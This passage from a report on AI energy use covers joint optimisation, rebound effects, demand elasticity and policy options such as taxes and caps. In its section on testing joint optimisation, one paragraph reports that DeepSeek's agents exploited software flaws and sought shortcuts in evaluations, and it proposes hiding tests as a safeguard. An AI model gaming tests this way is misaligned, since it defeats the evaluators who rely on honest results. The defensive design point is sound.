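| Faster inference engine, gradient checkpointing, LoRA, 16-bit numbers | 85.0% | 86.6% | −4.05% |

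Four of the five combinations saved less than predicted. Using 16-bit numbers saved 20.5% on its own, but only 12% after compilation, which translates the model into more efficient code for the GPU. Rajput and colleagues nevertheless describe the first three combinations as saving more than the sum of their parts. But in their own figures, compilation and 16-bit numbers saved 46.0% together, which is less than the 58.9% they get by adding the separate savings of 38.4% and 20.5%.

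The shortfall in the fourth row may arise because the prediction counts the saving from 16-bit numbers twice. Faster data loading alone gave almost exactly the same energy use and running time as 16-bit numbers alone, in both training and evaluation. That would be a strange coincidence, so the data-loading run may also have used 16-bit numbers. Fast attention software usually requires them too.

The last combination saved slightly more than predicted. One method can make another possible or more effective. When Meta stored one recommendation model in fewer bits, the model fitted on more power-efficient machines with less on-chip memory, and its response time improved by a factor of 2.5.

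Multiplying separately measured savings tends to overstate the combined saving. In Rajput and colleagues' three most successful low-loss combinations, the model used 5–14% more energy than expected from multiplying the separate savings. The gap can be much larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from the separate gains.

### How to test joint optimisation fairly

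All these results compare an optimised system with an older or simpler one. To measure what joint optimisation adds, researchers would need to compare it with what the same staff and computing budget could achieve if each stage had its own team and target.

A controlled trial could give many teams the same task, hardware, starting model, minimum quality and forecast of demand, and assign them at random to three groups:

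- In the separate group, specialists in data, experimentation, training and serving each minimise the cost of their own stage.
- In the joint group, the same mix of specialists minimises the total cost and can change any setting.
- In the pricing group, specialists work separately, but each stage's budget is charged for the costs it is expected to cause in the others.

Comparing the pricing group with the joint group would show whether companies need to reorganise their teams or only their budgets. If the pricing group did as well, a training team could stay separate as long as it paid the extra cost of serving a large model.

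Every team would need the same budget for experiments, and its final total would have to include what it spent on them. Otherwise, the joint group might win only because it had tried more options. Wu and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that researchers should count the effort of tuning when they judge training methods.

The trial would also have to count the energy used in every stage. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) gives an example in which moving a query from a 1,000-watt cloud system to a distilled model on a 5-watt chip cuts the energy per token nearly 200-fold. But it may take millions of queries to save as much energy as the teacher model used. Researchers could measure the serving energy of each finished system on the same set of requests, then calculate total energy for low, medium and high use. In theory, joint optimisation should bring little benefit at low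 use and more at high use.

Researchers could find out which savings overlap by testing every combination of each team's four most important changes. That would require 16 versions of each system, including one with none of the changes and one with all four.

The trial would need many teams, because some would do better than others through luck or skill. If the total costs of equally well-funded teams typically vary by about 10%, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two groups would require about 16 teams per group, or 48 across all three groups. Few companies would pay that many teams to solve the same problem.

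AI agents could make such a trial affordable. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) tests how well agents from several developers optimise training and serving systems, and gives them credit only for methods they have changed from the baseline. Researchers could give copies of one agent identical budgets and vary only their instructions and which settings they may change. This would equalise skill and effort better than any trial with people, but it would not measure the time that human teams spend on coordination.

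Agents might also meet the quality target by cheating. DeepSeek found that its agents exploited software flaws during training and looked for similar shortcuts in evaluations, so the trial would need to hide its tests and restrict the agents' access to the systems that run them. It would also need to cover several model sizes, because a trial limited to small models may miss savings that appear at larger scales.

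## Does efficiency cause the growth in demand, and could wider savings reverse it?

Efficiency gains have very probably caused some of the growth in AI use, because lower prices make more uses worthwhile. The available evidence does not show that these gains caused enough growth to raise total energy use. Over weeks or months, a price cut seems to raise use by roughly the same proportion or less. The response over several years could be much stronger, but researchers have not yet measured it.

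### When a saving raises total energy use

Suppose that the price of an AI service is proportional to its unit energy, e, and that the price elasticity of demand, ε, is the same at every price. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. Then

amount of work = A × e^(−ε)

where A stands for everything else that affects demand. Multiplying by the unit energy gives the total:

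total energy = A × e^(1−ε)

If ε is below 1, total energy falls as e falls. If ε is 1, total energy stays the same. If ε is above 1, the exponent is negative and an efficiency gain raises total energy use, an outcome called backfire.

Suppose engineers halve e, the energy used per unit of work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the amount of work grows by 41% and total energy use falls to 71% of its old level. The expected saving was 50% and the actual saving is 29%, so the rebound is 41%. With an elasticity of 1.5, work grows 2.8-fold, total energy use rises by 41% and the rebound is 183%.

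Prices rarely change in exact proportion to energy, though. Let s be the share of the price that falls in proportion to unit energy. A 1% fall in unit energy then cuts the price by s%, which raises the amount of work by about sε%. Total energy rises only if sε is greater than 1, so backfire requires an elasticity above 1/s.

The value of s depends on the kind of efficiency gain. A chip that does the same work at half the power saves only electricity, which was 4% of the price in the earlier example. Software that halves the time each answer takes on a chip also halves the chip cost per answer, so s is far larger. The table shows total energy, from a starting value of 100, after unit energy halves.

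| Elasticity | Whole price falls with energy | Half the price falls with energy | 4% of the price falls with energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 58 | 51 |
| 1 | 100 | 67 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 77 | 52 |

Gains that save only electricity therefore cause almost no rebound through prices. Most of the rebound risk comes from software and algorithms that save chip time, and these have also produced most of the recent savings in serving models.

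Sellers don't always pass savings on. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the company's serving software, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. OpenAI left Sol's price unchanged but cut the prices of two cheaper models, Terra by 20% and Luna by 80%.

Prices can also fall without any energy savings. Hull and Sattath analyse a proposal for digital currencies in which computers would earn the reward by doing calculations that customers want instead of making guesses, so the reward would subsidise computing. In one example, demand has an elasticity of 3 and the reward is worth a quarter of what customers spend on computing. The price falls by a sixth, customers buy 50% more computing, and total electricity use rises by 20% even though the guessing has stopped. An AI company that uses investors' money to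 sell below cost raises demand in a similar way, and the extra energy use does not result from efficiency gains.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

Most estimates of the elasticity of demand for computing come from cloud services, which rent out computers by the hour. Hull and Sattath found three such estimates. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya estimated 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, when the market was young. Jin, Peng and Wang (2026) found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, with an elasticity slightly above 1 for only one category of large customers. Brand and colleagues (2025) estimated about 0.5 in a market where customers could choose between machines on demand and cheaper spare capacity.

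If prices fell in proportion to energy use per unit, elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 would mean a rebound of 55–92% when energy use per unit halves. Most of the saving would disappear, but total energy use would still fall. But these studies cover ordinary cloud computing, and demand for AI may respond differently.

For AI itself, the most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Many companies host the same open models at different prices, so the researchers could see how sales of the same model changed with price. They had 32,539 observations, each covering one model from one host on one day.

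Their simplest comparison, across all models on the same day, gave an elasticity of 0.55. This is probably too low, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. When they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, they got 1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

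The elasticity of 1.11 measures how demand responds when one host cuts its price, and much of that host's new business comes from other hosts. If every host cut its price at once, each would attract fewer new customers. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts partly by price unless the customer picks one, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. An elasticity of 1.11 would be just enough for backfire if it applied to the whole market and the whole price fell in proportion to energy use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that backfire is unlikely in the short run, but that the response could be stronger in the long run because companies may take a long time to decide how to use AI.

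*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, also describes overall demand as inelastic. Companies keep paying for expensive models when the work is valuable, since an hour of a programmer's time costs far more than the tokens that save it. But the study reports that people used some very cheap models for many more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. The models differed in quality, so the study can't show how much of the extra use came from the low price.

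A large discount in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that the marketplace sold Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August. Three days into the sale, OpenAI cut its own prices, which brought the total discount to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, whose price had not changed. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

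The same data give two reasons to distrust those numbers. OpenAI had launched all three models on 9 July, so use of Terra and Luna might have grown quickly anyway. Also, the price of both models doubled when the sale ended, yet their combined daily use was 38% higher over the next six days than during the sale. Use was probably growing for reasons other than price, and if so, the discount didn't cause all of the earlier increase.

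Total use on the marketplace grew much less than use of the discounted models. Those models' share of all tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, about 11-fold, while their combined use rose at most 13.8-fold. Allowing for rounding, total use therefore grew by at most about a third. Some of that growth may have come from customers who normally bought directly from OpenAI and switched to get the discount.

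### Why a price cut on a better model proves little

AI prices often fall when a new model arrives. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra at 80% of the price of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and that Anthropic did the same with Claude Fable 5.2. Both models are also better than their predecessors, so an increase in sales could be due to the lower price, the higher quality or both.

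Suppose sales of such a model rise by 50%. If the 20% price cut caused the whole increase, the elasticity is about 1.8, well into the range where backfire is possible. But perhaps sales would have risen by 30% at the old price, because the new model can do jobs the old one could not. The price cut then accounts for a further 15%, and the elasticity is only about 0.6. Sales figures alone are not enough to tell which case is true.

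*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) includes both effects in its model of demand. In one version, each potential customer buys nothing below some minimum quality. A programmer who can't trust a model to change code safely won't use it for that job even if it is free. Once a new model meets that minimum, the programmer may buy millions of tokens at full price.

Quality therefore biases simple estimates of how sensitive buyers are to price. Comparing models on a single day understates this sensitivity, because better models cost more. Estimates over several years overstate it, because models become better and cheaper together, so the huge growth in AI use since 2022 is compatible with a low elasticity.

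Token counts add another complication, because one model may need fewer tokens than another for the same task. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 models take "a more direct path through work". If a company uses 20% more tokens but each token takes half the energy, its total energy use falls by 40%.

### What developers do with their savings

Developers also respond to efficiency gains. A laboratory that wants a model of fixed quality keeps the whole saving, but a laboratory with a fixed budget spends the saving on more computing. For the second laboratory,

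total energy = budget × operations per dollar × energy per operation

If better chips halve both the cost and the energy of each operation, the laboratory performs twice as many operations and uses the same energy as before, a rebound of exactly 100%. Wright and colleagues add that individual researchers also do more runs because each extra one seems less wasteful.

The largest training runs use more energy each year because developers have raised their spending on each run by 3.5× a year. By the rates given earlier, computing per dollar has grown about 1.43× a year and operations per joule about 1.72× a year. With a constant budget, energy per run would therefore have fallen by about 17% a year. With the increased spending, it nearly tripled each year. Morand and colleagues may be right that developers used their efficiency gains to build larger models, but the growth in energy use also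 required a great deal of new money.

Efficiency could still be one reason for the new money. Lu argues that scaling would stall without repeated efficiency gains, because each improvement takes disproportionately more computing. Lu uses a training curve of the same form as the one Gundlach and colleagues fitted, with an exponent of 0.063. On that curve, cutting the part of the loss above the floor by 10% takes about 5.3 times as much computing. Without efficiency gains, a developer would need about 5.3 times as much energy for that cut, and 5.3 times as much again for the next 10%.

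Lu also considers a developer that uses the same amount of energy every year. Without efficiency gains, four more years would raise cumulative computing to 5 times its starting level and cut the excess loss by about 10%. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, cumulative computing would reach 14.5 times its starting level and the excess loss would fall by about 15%. Energy use is the same in both cases by assumption, so efficiency affects only how much progress the developer makes with that energy.

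This is a good argument that continued scaling is affordable only if efficiency improves, but it doesn't show that efficiency gains lead developers to spend more. A developer may keep part of the saving if an extra 1% of computing brings too little benefit, but the same developer may double its budget if rivals are close behind, whether or not efficiency has improved.

### When chips or power run short

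The elasticity formula assumes that sellers can supply as much as customers want at the new price, but AI companies often can't. Du points out that hardware availability sets a hard limit on how far the cost of serving can fall. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) cites Amazon's chief executive, who said in July 2026 that the company would spend $220 billion that year and still lack the capacity to meet demand.

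When electricity supply limits how much computing a data centre can do, efficiency gains leave its energy use unchanged. Suppose a data centre has a 100-megawatt grid connection and more demand than it can meet. If new chips do twice as much work per joule, the owner installs enough of them to use all 100 megawatts and sells twice as much work. The rebound is 100%, and backfire is impossible until the owner gets a larger connection.

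When the supply of chips is the limit, whether an efficiency gain saves electricity depends on the type of gain. Faster software lets the same chips serve more customers while drawing about as much power as before. But if each chip needs half the power for the same work, the owner can't buy more chips to use the spare electricity, so total electricity use falls.

These limits delay the long-run effect of efficiency gains but don't remove it. If a 100-megawatt site doubles the work it does with the same power, and customers are waiting to buy at the current price, revenue per megawatt doubles, which gives the owner a strong reason to build another site. If there is no queue, the owner has to cut prices to sell the extra work, and revenue rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Profitable expansion then depends on the same condition as backfire.

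Over a single year, shortages of chips and power connections probably limited the recent growth in data-centre electricity use more than customers' demand did. Companies had ordered that equipment earlier, based on what they expected people to buy. Efficiency gains could have encouraged those orders by making future services look profitable, but so could better models or fear of falling behind.

### Why researchers disagree about the cause

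Luccioni and colleagues argue that direct measurements of AI's energy use miss its indirect effects. More efficient hardware makes it worthwhile to add AI to more products, and those products create demand for newer hardware. AI can also change how much energy other industries use. For example, it helps oil companies find and extract more fuel, and estimates of energy per query leave out the resulting emissions. In their view, business incentives, regulation and social habits determine whether a technical saving lasts.

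Their paper explains how such effects could arise but doesn't estimate their size. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate it for American commercial buildings, industry and freight in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*. They start from a break-even condition. If AI reduces the energy per unit of output by a fraction η, output has to grow by η ÷ (1 − η) to cancel the saving. For example, 25% growth in output cancels a 20% saving.

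He and colleagues estimate that, at full adoption, commercial buildings would save about 64 TWh a year across all fuels, while industry would use 366 TWh more and transport 328 TWh more. The net increase would be about 630 TWh a year, with a 90% range of 150 to 1,200 TWh. For comparison, America's data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. They found no estimates of AI's rebound effects in these sectors, so they borrowed figures from other technologies. The increase depends heavily on their assumption that demand for goods and freight responds strongly to lower costs.

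*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* makes a stronger claim about AI's own energy use. It accepts that demand for earlier services, such as search and video streaming, levelled off because people have limited time and attention, but argues that reasoning models have no such limit. A model can always think for longer, explore more possible solutions or generate more of its own training problems. According to the paper, even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, developers would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

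This is a good reason to doubt that data centres will repeat the 2010s, when efficiency nearly kept up with demand. But customers may not be willing to pay for all the computing a model can use. On Lu's curve, each equal improvement requires several times more computing than the last. A company might pay ten times as much for a slightly better answer to a question about drug design, but not for a slightly better summary of a meeting. Demand could level off for one task after another, although reasoning models have no technical limit on how much computing they can use.

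Their evidence of accelerating construction also has more than one explanation. They cite xAI, which says it built its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days and soon doubled it to 200,000 GPUs, and OpenAI, which says it aims to add a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. They conclude that access to computing has become the main constraint on competition. If so, companies would have reason to build even if efficiency did not improve.

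Data from OpenRouter support the view that competition and new abilities drive much of the growth. Demirer and colleagues found that a leading model typically kept its lead for only a few months in 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. The average price customers paid stayed fairly stable over the year, at about $1 per million tokens read and $2–4 per million tokens written. But the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold over two years. Instead of buying the same quality for much less, customers on average chose better models at similar prices.

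Lower token prices alone can't easily explain that pattern, because the average token did not become cheaper. But if efficiency had not improved, the better models would have been far too expensive for most of the work people gave them. Few customers would have wanted so many tokens without the new abilities, either. Efficiency was probably necessary for much of the growth, but this does not show how much growth a given efficiency gain causes by itself.

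Others expect the growth to end. Luccioni and colleagues cite a 2022 forecast by Patterson and others that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink" as models, chips and data centres improved. Energy use in the largest training runs has since risen. Luccioni and colleagues also cite Koomey and Masanet, who attributed earlier false alarms about computing to poor data and to forecasters' failure to allow for efficiency gains.

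There are some signs that demand for quality levels off. The best available model in December 2025 scored above 0.7 on one quality scale, but 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Translation seems to have reached the point where a better model adds little. The amount of translation may still be growing, though, and agents may create new uses for cheap models faster than people lose interest in the old uses.

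### What happens if the saving covers the full cycle

Joint optimisation is also subject to rebound, because a larger saving allows a larger price cut. In the earlier example, a serving team saves 34% of a model's lifetime computing by itself, and a joint effort saves 45%. If prices fell in proportion to computing and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, total computing would fall by 19% with the serving team's saving and by 26% with the joint one. If buyers responded more strongly, with an elasticity of 1.5, total computing would instead rise by 23% and 35% respectively.

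It can also lower the elasticity at which backfire begins, because it can move costs from serving to training. When several companies host the same open model, competition pushes the price towards the cost of serving the model, excluding the cost of training it.

In the earlier example from Sardana and colleagues, the smaller model takes 29% more computing to train but 55% less to serve, which saves 28% in total at 10 trillion tokens. If the price also falls by 55%, in line with the cost of serving, and the elasticity is 0.5, people use about 49% more tokens and the saving shrinks to 13%. With an elasticity of 1, they use 2.2 times as many tokens and total computing rises by 9%. Total computing breaks even at an elasticity of about 0.82 instead of 1.

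This calculation holds quality constant and assumes that host companies pass on the whole saving. A developer that sells its own closed model has to recover the cost of training, so its price would fall less. But the example shows that a design that minimises computing for an expected number of tokens can still raise total computing because its lower price attracts more use.

During experimentation, a research team with a fixed allowance would likewise use any saving to run more trials. Joint optimisation would then produce better models with the same energy. To use less energy, a company would have to reduce the team's allowance as well as the energy each trial uses.

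### What could turn savings into a lower total

Governments could keep energy demand from growing by taxing energy or carbon, but the tax would have to be high to offset a large efficiency gain. Suppose new software halves every cost of an AI service and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5. Total energy use would then rise by 41%, and holding it at its original level would require a tax that raised the new price by 26%. If electricity made up 4% of that price, electricity would have to become 7.5 times as expensive, rising for example from 8 cents to 60 cents per kWh.

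Carbon prices are usually much lower than that. At $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, electricity that emits 400 grams per kWh would cost an extra 4 cents per kWh, which would raise the price of the service in the same example by about 2%. A carbon price is more useful for changing how companies generate electricity, since clean power avoids the charge. The European Union (EU) has required power stations to hold permits for their emissions since 2005 under its Emissions Trading System.

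A tax on AI use would affect prices more directly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on the tokens that models process for final customers. They aim to replace tax revenue lost to automation, not to save energy, and they list Jevons' paradox among the objections. With an elasticity of 1, a 10% tax on all use would cut the number of tokens by about 9% if sellers passed it on in full. Efficiency gains that halved prices every year would cancel that effect in less than two months.

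A token tax would also be a crude way to save energy, because a token from a small model can take far less energy than one from a large model. A tax on FLOPs would reflect model size better, but not chip efficiency. Irwin and colleagues consider both proposed taxes easy to audit but think a FLOP tax is more likely to discourage innovation.

A cap limits total use directly. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* suggests limiting the energy available to data centres for AI, or giving people and institutions budgets for computing. If the cap holds, rebound can't raise total energy use, and efficiency gains let people do more within the limit. This is the only measure discussed here whose result doesn't depend on an estimate of elasticity. However, companies could move computing to countries without a cap. These limits are also proposals, and the paper doesn't work out how governments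 would divide the allowance among companies.

The EU's emissions trading system caps emissions from power stations and other large sources, but not electricity use, so data centres in the EU can still increase their total energy use. If they use more fossil-fuelled power, the extra demand for permits raises the permit price, and other companies have to emit less as long as the cap stays the same.

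Limits on grid connections act as a local cap. Luccioni and colleagues reported in 2025 that Ireland and the Netherlands had stopped construction of new data centres in certain regions. Such a limit prevents local backfire while it lasts, but developers can build elsewhere or generate their own power, as xAI has done with natural gas. These limits are also usually meant to protect the grid, so governments have reason to relax them once new power lines or power stations are ready.

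In the United States, scarcity has raised prices instead. He and colleagues mention record prices in the auctions in which PJM, a grid operator in the eastern part of the country, pays power stations to be available when demand is high. Higher electricity prices give data centres a reason to use less power at those times, but are unlikely to reduce total demand much because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI.

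Reporting rules don't limit energy use by themselves, but regulators need reliable figures to set a tax or enforce a cap. Since 2024, the EU has required data centres with a computing power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy use. Its AI Act also requires developers of most general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) goes further, recommending that independent auditors check companies' figures and that developers complete a life-cycle assessment before releasing a model or deploying it on a large scale. This assessment would count data, experiments, training, serving and hardware together, so a company could not report a saving in one stage while leaving out the extra energy it caused in another.
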